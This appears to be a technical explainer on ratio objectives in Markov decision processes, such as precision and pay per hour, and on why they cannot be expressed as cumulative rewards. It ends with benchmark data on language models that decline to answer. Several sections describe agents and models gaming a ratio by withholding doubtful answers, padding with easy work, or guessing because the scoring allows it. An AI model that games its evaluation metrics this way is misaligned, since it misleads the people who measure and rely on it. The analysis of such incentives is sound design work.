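# Objectives that are ratios or percentages, and why they cannot be written as cumulative rewards

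## Ratio objectives and the decision model behind them

A ratio objective is a goal whose score is one running total divided by another. People set such goals when they care about efficiency more than volume. A sales office wants more successes per attempt. The designer of a question-answering system that may stay silent wants high precision, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers given. A chemical plant operator wants to maximize the share of time the plant spends in a safe state.

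In all of these, the decision-maker's behavior affects the denominator as well as the numerator. Suppose the question-answering system receives 100 questions, answers them all and gets 80 right, for a precision of 0.80. If it instead answers only the 20 questions on which it is most confident and gets 19 right, its precision rises to 0.95. The second behavior is better by precision, even though it gives users 61 fewer correct answers.

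The operator's choices affect the denominator even when the objective is a share of time, because decision models usually advance from decision to decision, not from minute to minute. If a repair takes six hours and an inspection ten minutes, the choice between them changes how much time the next step adds to the denominator. *Modelling, Reduction and Analysis of Markov Automata (extended version)* (2013) expresses the long-run fraction of time spent in a chosen set of states as the ratio of two accumulated costs, for systems that mix choices with random delays.

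The standard theory of sequential decisions assumes that an agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and provides methods for finding the behavior with the largest expected total. A ratio of two totals generally cannot be written as a total of such rewards, so these methods do not apply to it directly. Many of them can be adapted, though how many depends on details that the everyday wording of a ratio leaves open.

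### The model and its totals

The usual model for making a series of decisions with random outcomes is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

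A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The choice may depend on the whole history and may involve a random draw. A policy is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it involves no random draw. A run is one sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions that the process can produce. Since every step involves chance, one policy has many possible runs. E[·] denotes the average over these runs, weighted by their probabilities.

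The reward function r(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The cumulative reward of a run is the sum r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … . If the run never ends, this sum may be infinite. The common remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its undiscounted value. *Markov-Renewal Programming* (Jewell, 1962) also interprets discounting as a constant chance that the process stops at any moment. The other remedy is to use the long-run average, which is the limit of the total reward divided by the number of steps as the run grows longer.

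A ratio objective needs two such functions instead of one. Call them n(s, a) and d(s, a), and write their totals over a run as

N = Σₜ n(sₜ, aₜ) and D = Σₜ d(sₜ, aₜ).

The objective is N divided by D. For successes per attempt, d is 1 whenever the agent makes an attempt, and n is 1 whenever the attempt succeeds. In this case, n may also have to depend on the next state. For precision, d counts answers and n counts correct answers. For the share of time in a safe state, d is the duration of the step, and n equals d if the state is safe and 0 otherwise.

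*Optimal Nudging* (2015) uses the same construction under other names. It defines a policy's value as the expected sum of its rewards from a fixed starting state, its cost as the expected sum of its action costs, and its gain as the value divided by the cost. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2024) notes that the long-run average reward is the special case in which every action costs 1. Its example of the general case is a cleaning robot that should collect a lot of trash while conserving energy.

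A ratio objective is undefined when its denominator is zero. For example, a system that never answers has a precision of 0/0. Chen and colleagues avoid a zero denominator by making every cost positive. Von Essen and Jobstmann (2011), in *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, allow costs of zero and add 1 to the denominator, which makes no difference in the limit if the accumulated cost grows without bound.

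On an endless run, the quotient may also fail to converge. Von Essen and Jobstmann describe a process that spends 1 step in state q, then 2 in state r, then 4 in q, then 8 in r, and so on. If d is 1 everywhere and n is 1 only in r, the quotient is the share of steps spent in r so far, which keeps oscillating between about one third and two thirds. (They give the extremes as 0 and 1, but when blocks only double in length, the earlier ones never become negligible.) Their definition takes the lower of the two limits as the value of the run.

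With finitely many states and a stationary policy, such runs have probability zero. If the process is also unichain, meaning every fixed policy settles into a single recurrent set of states, the long-run quotient is the same from every starting state.

### An agent that may decline work

A small example shows how much a sum objective and a ratio objective can differ. In each cycle, an agent searches for 1 hour and then finds one of two types of job with equal probability. A type 1 job pays 10 and takes 4 hours, and a type 2 job pays 3 and takes 3 hours. The agent can accept or decline the job, and then the next cycle starts.

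This MDP has three states: searching, facing a type 1 job, and facing a type 2 job. The function n is pay and d is hours. Declining a job pays nothing and takes no time. A deterministic stationary policy specifies only which types of job to accept, so there are four such policies.

| Jobs accepted | Expected pay per cycle | Expected hours per cycle | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.44 |
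| Type 1 only | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Type 2 only | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy of accepting both has an expected pay of ½ · 10 + ½ · 3 = 6.5 and an expected time of 1 + ½ · 4 + ½ · 3 = 4.5 hours. The last column is E[N]/E[D] rather than E[N/D], which is the average of each cycle's ratio. E[N]/E[D] is the agent's long-run hourly income, because after many cycles the total pay and total hours are both close to the number of cycles times their expected values per cycle.

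An agent that maximizes pay per cycle accepts both jobs. Like an agent maximizing cumulative reward, it takes a type 2 job because the job pays 3 and declining it pays nothing. An agent that maximizes pay per hour declines the type 2 job and earns 1.67 an hour instead of 1.44. It declines because a type 2 job earns 3 in three hours, while searching for and doing type 1 jobs earns an average of 5 in the same time.

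Whether the agent should reject the type 2 job therefore depends on what else it could do with the time. Changing the search time can change the decision, even if each job's pay and duration stay the same. If searching takes s hours, the agent earns 5/(s + 2) per hour by accepting only type 1 jobs and 6.5/(s + 3.5) per hour by accepting both types. The two rates are equal at s = 3, and if searching takes longer than that, the agent should accept every job it finds.

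Accepting only some type 2 jobs does not help either. If the agent accepts each one with probability q, its rate is (5 + 1.5q)/(3 + 1.5q), which falls steadily from 1.67 at q = 0 to 1.44 at q = 1.

The job example has the same form as the problem of prey choice in biology, with energy in place of pay and handling time in place of hours. *Game-Theoretic Methods for Functional Response and Optimal Foraging Behavior* analyzes a predator that meets two types of prey and maximizes its rate of energy gain. The predator should always attack the type with more energy per unit of handling time, and it should attack the other type either always or never. *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)* gives the usual acceptance rule, which is to take an item only if its energy per unit of handling time at least equals the long-run average intake rate. In the job example,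 the average is 1.67, so type 1 meets the rule at 2.5 per hour of work and type 2 does not at 1 per hour.

Whether the hourly agent or the per-cycle agent has the better policy depends on whether time or cycles are limited. With 200 cycles and unlimited time, accepting both jobs earns about 1,300, while accepting only type 1 earns about 1,000. With 900 hours and unlimited cycles, accepting both still earns about 1,300, but accepting only type 1 earns about 1,500. The crab plover study describes a limit of the foraging rule that is consistent with this. The rule applies to animals that spend all their time searching for and handling prey, and it is less reliable when an animal can find and handle food faster than it can digest it.

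Jewell found the same split in a more general setting, where the time between transitions is random and may depend on the action. His smallest example has a single state, with a reward R at each return to it and a period ν between returns. The policy with the largest R earns the most reward per transition, while the policy with the largest R/ν earns the most per unit of time. He called it "a disturbing feature" of such problems that the optimal policy may depend on whether the number of transitions or the time goes to infinity. As the discounting vanishes, the best policy is again the one with the most reward per unit of time.

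The denominator can be something other than time, such as wear. Kordonis, Charalampidis and Haessig, in *Approximately Optimal Control of MDPs over a Long Operation-Dependent Time Horizon*, consider a battery that trades with the power grid. Using the battery can earn money but also wears it out, and its life ends when the accumulated wear reaches a fixed capacity. An operator who maximizes income per hour may use the battery so hard that the income stops early. Maximizing income per unit of wear is the better plan over the battery's life. Kordonis and colleagues prove that, if the capacity is large enough, the policy with the best ratio of income to wear comes within any chosen margin of the best possible lifetime income per unit of capacity. The proof assumes certain conditions on which policies earn money and which cause wear, and it gives no guarantee for batteries with short lives.

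### Where the problem comes from

Ratio problems entered the study of Markov decision processes in 1962. Kordonis and colleagues trace ratio objectives to two papers in the same journal issue that year, Derman's (1962) *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, which derived optimal rules for controlled systems by linear programming, and Klein's *Inspection—Maintenance—Replacement Schedules Under Markovian Deterioration*. Jewell's report of the same year extended the theory to actions that take varying amounts of time, a setting now known as the semi-Markov decision process. In biology, *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* credits Emlen, and MacArthur and Pianka, with the pioneering work on prey choice. The literature has never agreed on a name for ratio problems. They are the subject of Ren and Krogh's (2005) *Markov decision Processes with fractional costs*, Zadorojniy,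 Osogami and Davidovich's *A Rigorous Risk-aware Linear Approach to Extended Markov Ratio Decision Processes*, and Suttle, Zhang and colleagues' (2021) *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes*, so a search for the term in one title will miss the other two papers.

### The order of decisions

A designer specifying a ratio objective has several choices to make, each of which narrows the next. The first is whether the ratio is needed at all. If the agent's behavior cannot change the denominator D, as when the agent gets exactly 200 cycles and the goal is to maximize pay per cycle, then dividing by D changes no ranking and an ordinary sum of rewards is enough.

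If D does vary, the designer has to decide what goes into N and D. In the job example, the best policy for the same agent depends on whether we count cycles or hours. Even a well-chosen pair of counts does not guarantee useful work. Chen and colleagues warn that a system may maximize its efficiency "by doing useless things", so they also require their robot to keep returning to certain target states.

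The designer next has to choose which average to optimize. If pay and hours are pooled over many runs, the objective is expected total pay divided by expected total hours. If each run is judged by its own pay per hour, the objective is the expected value of that ratio. The designer also has to decide whether and when a run ends, and whether all steps last equally long.

It makes sense to pick a method only at this point. For a quotient of expected totals, the designer can subtract λ for each unit of D and go back to maximizing a sum. For an expected quotient, the agent generally has to keep track of the totals so far. The designer should check the resulting policy's N and D separately as well as their quotient, because a precision of 0.95 may mean 19 right answers out of 20 or 950 out of 1,000.

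## Testing whether an objective can be written as a sum of rewards

An objective is additive if it equals the expected value of some cumulative reward. Testing a ratio N/D starts with checking whether the agent's policy can change D. If D is the same on every run, whatever the agent does, then a reward of n(s, a)/D at each step sums to N/D, where n(s, a) is the amount that step adds to N.

Suppose an agent gets exactly 50 episodes, or separate tries at a task, and its score is the share that succeed. It cannot skip an episode, so D is 50 under every policy. The designer can give a reward of 1 for each success and divide the total by 50, so an agent with 40 successes scores 0.8. The share of time a plant spends in a safe state over a fixed horizon of T equal steps works the same way. Each safe step gets a reward of 1/T, so 700 safe steps out of 1,000 add up to 0.7.

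The sum of these rewards no longer matches the objective once the agent can skip episodes or the plant can shut down early. If the plant breaks down after 100 steps, 90 of them safe, the fraction of safe steps is 0.9, but rewards of 1/1,000 per safe step add up to only 0.09.

How constant D has to be depends on which average the designer wants. For the ratio of expectations, E[N]/E[D], it is enough that E[D] is the same for every policy. This is not enough for the expected ratio, E[N/D]. Suppose a run has 10 attempts or 100, depending on the weather. The policy has no influence on D, but a success adds 0.1 to the ratio in a short run and 0.01 in a long one, so giving the same reward for every success puts too little weight on successes in short runs relative to those in long runs.

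If a run never ends, no fixed reward per safe step adds up to the share of safe steps, because the reward 1/T shrinks to zero as the horizon T grows without limit. The designer can instead optimize the long-run average, which *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) lists as a standard criterion in reinforcement learning. This criterion differs from a discounted sum. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and proves that long-run averages can express a task that discounted rewards cannot, even when a small automaton tracks past events and changes the reward accordingly.

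An objective with a varying denominator can sometimes be replaced by a sum of rewards. Suppose a car drives a fixed 300-mile route and is scored by miles per gallon. The driver affects only the gallons used, so a reward of −1 per gallon ranks any two trips correctly. But it can misrank policies when fuel use is random. A driving style that uses 10 or 30 gallons with equal probability averages 20 gallons, while a steadier style always uses 18. The steadier style has the higher expected total reward, but its expected miles per gallon are 16.7, compared with 20 for the first style.

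### Exchanging halves of runs

When D varies, a more general test is to cut runs in half and recombine them. Let A and A′ be two possible first halves that have the same length and end in the same state. Let B and B′ be two possible second halves that start from that state. AB is the run that consists of A followed by B. If f is a cumulative reward, then f(AB) is an amount earned during A plus an amount earned during B, so

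f(AB) + f(A′B′) = f(AB′) + f(A′B).

Both sides contain the reward from each of the four halves exactly once. This still holds with discounting, which weights each step by its position in the run. Since A and A′ are equally long, B gets the same weights after either of them.

Let f be the number of successes per attempt. Suppose A has 1 success in 1 attempt, A′ has 0 in 1, B has 1 in 1, and B′ has 9 in 9. Combining A with B gives 2/2, and combining A′ with B′ gives 9/10, so the left side is 1.9. Combining A with B′ gives 10/10, and combining A′ with B gives 1/2, so the right side is 1.5. The two sides differ, so the success ratio cannot be written as a cumulative reward.

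The ratio in this example cannot be written as a sum of rewards because the effect of each attempt depends on how many attempts follow it. Replacing A′ with A turns a failure into a success, which raises the ratio by 0.5 if one more attempt follows but by only 0.1 if nine follow. In a sum of rewards, the same replacement would change the total by the same amount whatever came next.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) expresses a closely related condition as a choice between lotteries. It is one of the paper's conditions for representing a goal as maximizing expected cumulative reward, in the case where the sum is undiscounted. If two histories are equally likely and one of them must get an extra step at the front, it should not matter which one. Suppose the histories are 1 success in 1 attempt and 9 in 9, and the extra step is a failure. Adding the failure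 to the short history gives an expected ratio of (0.5 + 1.0)/2 = 0.75, while adding it to the long one gives (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Someone who cares about the expected ratio would therefore much rather have the failure in the long history, which violates the condition.

The exchange test also covers rewards whose weights follow another function of time. One example is hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt for some constant k. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a model of people who prefer $1 now to $2 in a week, but also prefer $2 in 20 weeks to $1 in 19. These preferences reverse as the dates move closer, but from any fixed starting date the score is still a weighted sum of rewards, so it passes the exchange test.

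The test does not cover discounts that depend on what happens in a step. Bowling and colleagues allow these, so a success could set the discount to zero, and later rewards would count for nothing. The four runs above do not rule this out, because both runs that begin with a success have a ratio of 1.0. A condition that Bowling and colleagues take from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh does rule it out. It requires that two histories compare the same way after the same step is put in front of both. The ratio violates this condition, because one success in one attempt and nine in nine are tied at 1.0, but with a failure in front they score 0.5 and 0.9.

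### No sum of rewards ranks the runs correctly

The exchange test shows that the ratio itself is not a sum. A sum might still rank runs in the same order as the ratio, which would be enough for choosing between them. For example, the product of a list of positive numbers fails the exchange test, but its logarithm is a sum and ranks the lists identically.

The success ratio has no such substitute. Let A be ten steps in which the agent succeeds once and abstains nine times, and let A′ be ten steps in which it succeeds eight times and fails twice. Both end in the same state. From there, the agent either abstains for ten steps or fails ten times.

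| First ten steps | Ratio if ten abstentions follow | Ratio if ten failures follow |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 success, 9 abstentions | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| A′: 8 successes, 2 failures | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/20 = 0.40 |

A is better if the agent makes no more attempts, because its single success gives a perfect ratio. A′ is better if ten failures follow, because even a few failures sharply lower a ratio based on one success.

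Suppose some per-step reward ranked all four runs as the ratio does. Let g(A) and g(A′) be the total rewards collected in the first ten steps, and let h be the total reward from ten abstentions starting at step eleven. The first column of ratios requires g(A) + h > g(A′) + h, so g(A) > g(A′). Let k be the total reward from the ten failures. The second column requires g(A) + k < g(A′) + k, so g(A) < g(A′). These cannot both be true, so no such reward exists. Because h and k cancel whatever their values, discounting or changing the rewards over time does not help.

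The order of events doesn't affect a ratio, so we can also put the ten failures first. The runs then start with the same ten failures, and by the condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, a shared opening should not change the runs' ranking. Here it reverses the ranking, which also rules out discounts that depend on the step.

A similar reversal affects whole policies when the objective is the ratio of expectations. Suppose policy X always makes one attempt and succeeds, Y always succeeds at 8 of 10 attempts, and Z always fails at all 10. X has a ratio of 1.0 and Y has 0.8. If the agent tosses a coin at the start and follows X on heads and Z on tails, the expected totals are 0.5 successes and 5.5 attempts, a ratio of 0.09. If it follows Y instead of X on heads, they are 4 and 10, a ratio of 0.40.

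No cumulative reward can produce this reversal, even one that depends on the entire history. A coin toss between two policies has an expected reward halfway between theirs, so if X earns more than Y, a toss between X and Z earns more than a toss between Y and Z. This property, called independence, is one of the standard axioms of expected utility that Bowling and colleagues adopt. The expected ratio does satisfy independence. It is 0.5 for the toss with X and 0.4 for the toss with Y, so the toss with X still ranks higher.

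### What the tempting substitutes optimize

The simplest substitute is to give a reward of 1 for each success, which optimizes the number of successes. In the earlier example of the question-answering system, answering all 100 questions earns a total reward of 80, while answering only the 20 safest earns 19. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the system maximizes its reward by answering every question it has any chance of getting right, even if that lowers its precision.

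Another common choice is to give a reward of 1 for each success and a fixed penalty c for each failure. With c = 3, answering everything scores 80 − 60 = 20, and answering selectively scores 19 − 3 = 16. With c = 4, the totals are 0 and 15, so answering selectively scores higher.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses c, it always takes c right answers to offset one wrong one. An answer therefore raises the expected total if its probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.8 for a penalty of 4. With precision, the threshold depends on the precision so far. An answer that is 85 percent likely to be right tends to raise a precision of 0.80 and lower one of 0.95. The sum also depends on the number of answers. With a penalty of 4, getting 90 right out of 100 earns 50, while getting 19 right out of 20 earns only 15, even though the precision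 is 0.95 rather than 0.90.

A fixed penalty cannot reproduce the ranking reversal either. With a penalty of 4 per failure, A earns 1 and A′ earns 8 − 8 = 0. After ten more failures they have −39 and −40, so A is still ahead, even though its ratio is now 0.09 and that of A′ is 0.40. For the ratio of expectations, however, a suitable penalty makes the policy with the best ratio also the one with the best sum. This penalty has to match the best achievable ratio, which the designer usually does not know in advance. A later section explains how to find it.

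A designer might instead use a ratio as the reward at each step, for example n/d for each action. In the job example from the previous section, accepting either type of job would then give more reward than declining, so the agent would accept both and earn 1.44 an hour instead of 1.67. For successes per attempt, n/d is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so this again rewards volume.

Using the running ratio N/D as the reward after every step causes a different problem, because it counts early results repeatedly. Consider an agent that succeeds on its first step, abstains for eight steps and then fails. Its ratio is 1.0 for nine steps and 0.5 on the last, so its rewards total 9.5. A second agent fails on its first step and then succeeds nine times. Its rewards are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 9/10, which total about 7.1. The first agent receives more total reward even though its final ratio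 is 0.5 and the second agent's is 0.9.

Using the current ratio as the reward at each step is a mistake, because only the changes in the ratio add up to its final value. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) instead use the change in the objective as the reward. The second agent would get 0 for its failure, then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, for a total of 0.9. These rewards differ even though every step after the first is a success, because each reward depends on the counts so far. Nägele and colleagues therefore add the necessary information to the state, which allows the expected ratio to be written as an expected sum of rewards.

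### How far the result reaches

The ranking argument for runs applies to rewards that are defined on the original state and that the designer fixes before knowing how the environment behaves. It requires A and A′ to end in the same state. If the state includes the counts, A ends with one attempt and A′ with ten, so the reward for the next failure can differ between them. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward on the full history can represent any preferences that satisfy the expected-utility axioms, because the reward at each step can equal the change in utility.

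The argument also needs both continuations to be possible. If every run ended after ten steps, there would be no later failures to reverse the order of A and A′. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe an extreme case where knowing the environment helps. When the possible paths form a tree, the current state determines the whole history, so a reward on states can represent any transformation of an ordinary return. They consider this a poor solution because the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would produce different behavior elsewhere. For ratios, it would also work only for the expected ratio. The coin-toss reversal rules out representing the full ranking by E[N]/E[D], even with a reward that depends on the whole history.

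*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines more generally which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current step. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of runs, and the paper gives examples of each that no such reward can express.

In the main example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. The good runs are (a₁, a₂) and (a₂, a₁), and the bad runs are (a₁, a₁) and (a₂, a₂). By the exchange identity, the two good runs have the same combined reward as the two bad runs, so the good runs cannot both have a higher reward than both bad ones. The good action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first, much as the amount a failure lowers a percentage depends on the other attempts.

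Abel and colleagues also give a mechanical test for a known environment. It treats the rewards as unknown numbers and turns each required comparison between runs into a linear inequality. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under such inequalities, then finds suitable rewards or establishes that none exist. A designer could list some runs, calculate their ratios and apply this test. The four runs in the table would be enough to make the inequalities unsolvable. If the test does find rewards, they are only certain to work for the listed runs in that environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single set of rewards works in all of them.

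Skalse and Abate consider objectives that combine the expected discounted totals of several rewards. They prove that if a single reward on the same states ranks policies the way such an objective does, then a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. For the ratio of expectations E[N]/E[D], we can compare the two rankings by plotting each policy as a point, with E[D] on the horizontal axis and E[N] on the vertical axis. Policies with the same ratio lie on a line through the origin, while policies with the same weighted sum lie on a line parallel to those for other sums. The two rankings therefore generally differ, though they can agree in special cases, such as when E[D] is the same for every policy.

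These results concern rankings of policies, but an agent that can always find the best policy doesn't need a full ranking. Skalse and Abate note that some reward makes any given deterministic stationary policy optimal, so a designer who already knew the best policy could write a reward for it. Like Subramani and colleagues, they focus on rankings because learning algorithms in complex environments often stop at an imperfect policy. A reward with the right optimum can still lead such an algorithm to keep the worse of two imperfect policies.

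## Choosing what to count in the numerator and the denominator

A ratio N/D rises when N grows or D shrinks. An agent that decides how often to try can do either, and shrinking D is often easier. Suppose a system has given 100 answers, 80 of them right. Correcting five wrong answers would raise its precision to 0.85. Withholding six wrong answers instead would raise it to 80/94, which is also about 0.85. To withhold an answer, the system needs only some sense that it is doubtful and doesn't have to know the right one.

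The agent can also raise the ratio by doing extra easy work. If the same system answers another 100 questions, all easy enough that it gets them right, its precision rises to 180/200 = 0.90, although it is no better at the original questions.

### Precision is highest with a single answer

Suppose a system has one candidate answer for each of four questions, with confidences of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and that these confidences are accurate, so an answer with a confidence of 0.8 is right 80 percent of the time. If the system gives only the first answer, its expected precision is 0.99. Adding the second answer lowers it to 0.945, adding the third to 0.897, and adding the fourth to about 0.82. Meanwhile, the expected number of right answers rises from 0.99 to 3.29.

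Other confidences would give the same result. Each added answer pulls the average toward its own confidence, so including any less certain answer gives a lower score than answering only the surest questions. If the supply of questions is endless, the best policy is to answer only the surest kind, however rare it is. A system that is nearly certain about one question in ten thousand, and less certain about the rest, would leave the other 9,999 unanswered.

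The job-seeking agent from the first section does not become this selective, because every search adds an hour to D whether or not the agent accepts the job. Suppose instead that D counted only hours worked, and that a third type of job paid 12 for 4 hours of work but turned up once in a thousand searches. The agent would maximize its pay per hour worked by taking only that job, which pays 3 per hour. It would then earn about 12 for every thousand hours spent searching and working.

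### When the denominator is zero

An agent that never tries has a success rate of 0/0, so the designer has to decide what value to assign it. The choice matters even if the agent usually tries, because some runs may contain no attempts.

Suppose each run offers one attempt. The chance of success is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.5 in the other half, and the agent can tell which kind of run it is in. The table gives the average success rate per run under four conventions.

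| Treatment of a run with no attempt | Always try | Try only in easy runs | Never try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined, so left out of the average | 0.70 | 0.90 | undefined |
| Counts as 0 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Counts as 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Add 1 to every denominator | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0 |

If the average leaves out empty runs, the agent does best by skipping hard runs. Statistical software that drops missing values without warning leaves out empty runs even if the designer didn't intend it.

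Counting an empty run as 0 makes it worthwhile to try every time, even at poor odds. This suits tasks where failures do little harm. But it only guards against making no attempt at all. In the four-answer example, the system would still give its surest answer and stop.

Counting an empty run as 1 gives a perfect score to an agent that never does anything, although the choice has some logic, since a system that says nothing makes no false statements.

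Adding 1 to the denominator has the same effect as adding one failed attempt to every run. Von Essen and Jobstmann add the 1 on endless runs, where they minimize a cost ratio, such as requests per useful acknowledgment from a server. A run scores 0, the best possible value, if the numerator eventually stops growing, even if the denominator stops too. If the numerator keeps growing after the denominator stops, the value is infinite.

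Adding 1 gives an idle agent the worst possible score when it maximizes successes per attempt, but the best possible score when it minimizes failures per attempt.

Some designers assume that the denominator is never zero. *A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control under service-level type constraints* (Sun and Schwarzkopf, 2026) maximizes a retailer's gross margin per dollar of inventory and assumes that every permitted plan holds some inventory. That assumption makes the ratio well defined, but a plan with very little inventory could still have the highest ratio.

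### Guards and what they cost

A designer can discourage idleness and excessive caution by changing the score or by restricting which policies are allowed. The table shows several scores as the four candidate answers are added one at a time, surest first. For the F-measure, there are four right answers to find, one per question.

| Score | 1 answer | 2 answers | 3 answers | 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
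| Precision, N/D | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.897 | 0.823 |
| One failure added, N/(D + 1) | 0.495 | 0.630 | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| F-measure | 0.396 | 0.630 | 0.769 | 0.823 |
| Right answers per question offered | 0.248 | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.823 |
| Right answers minus 3 × wrong answers, per question offered | 0.240 | 0.390 | 0.440 | 0.290 |

The simplest guard is a minimum number of attempts. If the system must give at least three answers, it gives the three surest and has a precision of 0.897. But the minimum doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. When they are hard, the system has to guess to reach three answers, and when they are easy, it stops at three even if the fourth answer is almost as sure as the others. An agent that can choose its own tasks may also meet the minimum with trivial ones.

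Setting a minimum on recall or throughput makes the requirement depend on useful output. Recall is the share of the available right answers that the system gives. Sun and Schwarzkopf similarly require products to be in stock for a minimum share of the time. Otherwise, a retailer could raise its margin per dollar of inventory by letting products run out. The designer has to choose both the minimum and what to average over. Sun and Schwarzkopf average over products, so one product can often be out of stock if others are in stock enough to make up for it. They also find that for some groups of products, every available plan already meets the minimum, so the requirement changes nothing.

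Pseudo-counts are imaginary attempts that the designer adds to the real ones. If the designer adds *a* successes and *b* failures, the score becomes (*N* + *a*)/(*D* + *a* + *b*). With *a* = *b* = 5, an agent with 1 success in 1 attempt scores 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and an agent with 90 successes in 100 attempts scores 95/110 ≈ 0.86, so a single lucky attempt no longer beats a long, good record.

Another attempt raises the expected score if its chance of success is greater than the current adjusted ratio. Before the first attempt, that ratio is a/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures. If the designer sets it too high, the agent does best by never trying. With 19 imaginary successes and 1 imaginary failure, an agent that never tries scores 0.95, and an attempt with a 0.9 chance of success would lower its expected score. The effect of pseudo-counts also fades as real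 attempts accumulate, so they do little to stop an agent from becoming too selective over a long run.

The F-measure avoids this fading. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. If M is the number of right answers there were to find, then P = N/D and R = N/M, and the formula simplifies to

F = 2N/(D + M).

Apart from the factor of 2, this is precision with M imaginary failures added, so the guard grows with the size of the task. Giving another answer raises F if its chance of being right is greater than F/2. F is at most 1, so this threshold is never above 0.5, and the system in the table should give all four answers.

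Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, use the F-measure in SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that a language model may decline to answer. They warn that this measure rewards guessing whenever a model is at least 50 percent sure. The formula implies that guessing can help at lower confidence too. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38 percent, so guessing would have raised its expected score whenever it was more than 19 percent sure.

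A weighted version of the F-measure, (1 + β²)N/(D + β²M), lets the designer reduce this incentive by setting β below 1. With β = 0.5, the system in the table should give three answers instead of four.

The designer can also choose a denominator the agent cannot alter, such as all the tasks offered. The ratio then becomes an ordinary sum of rewards, but declining a task earns no more than failing at it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four prominent language model benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, all give no credit for declining, so guessing never scores worse than declining. The designer must also check that the agent cannot alter the number of tasks offered. A support system, for example, can reduce that number by driving away customers with difficult problems. People can also disagree about what belongs in the denominator, as in the dispute over the denominator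 for a Bitcoin miner's share of rewards.

Subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer removes the incentive to guess, but the designer then has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by all 6,000 questions in the benchmark. A model that never answered would score 0, and only three of the 36 models tested scored higher. The model that answered least often still attempted 42 percent of the questions.

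### Language models that decline to answer

Two language models can have almost the same precision and very different numbers of right answers. Wei and colleagues report both "correct given attempted", which divides right answers by questions attempted, and "overall correct", which divides them by all questions. On the revised 1,000-question benchmark in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 is right on 54.1 percent of the questions it attempts, and GPT-5 on 53.8 percent. But Claude Opus 4 attempts only 35.5 percent of the questions, so its "overall correct" score is 19.2 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for GPT-5.

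Claude Opus 4 gives 192 right answers and about 163 wrong ones, while GPT-5 gives 509 right and about 437 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, GPT-5 has the higher total as long as a wrong answer loses less than about 1.16 points. With a larger penalty, Claude Opus 4 is ahead. The F-measure puts GPT-5 far ahead, 52.3 to 28.3, but it assumes a particular penalty for errors, and users who are harmed more by errors would choose differently.

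Declining to answer can be a clear improvement. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which both give accurate responses to 38.8 percent of questions. Llama declines more often and gives false responses to 30 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for Gemma. Llama's denominator is smaller because it answers fewer questions, but it gives just as many accurate responses. *KGHaluBench* also includes models that decline about half of all questions, and describes this as a problem for usefulness.

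A badly chosen denominator can make an improvement look like a setback. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50 percent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 30/40, or 75 percent, although it still gets 30 wrong.

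A model can also easily lower this rate by declining to answer. On one version of the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the small model MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent, while GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy. Rankings by accuracy and by the index can also differ. In a later version from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 is still the most accurate, at 68 percent, but ranks third on the index.

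### Training a model on precision

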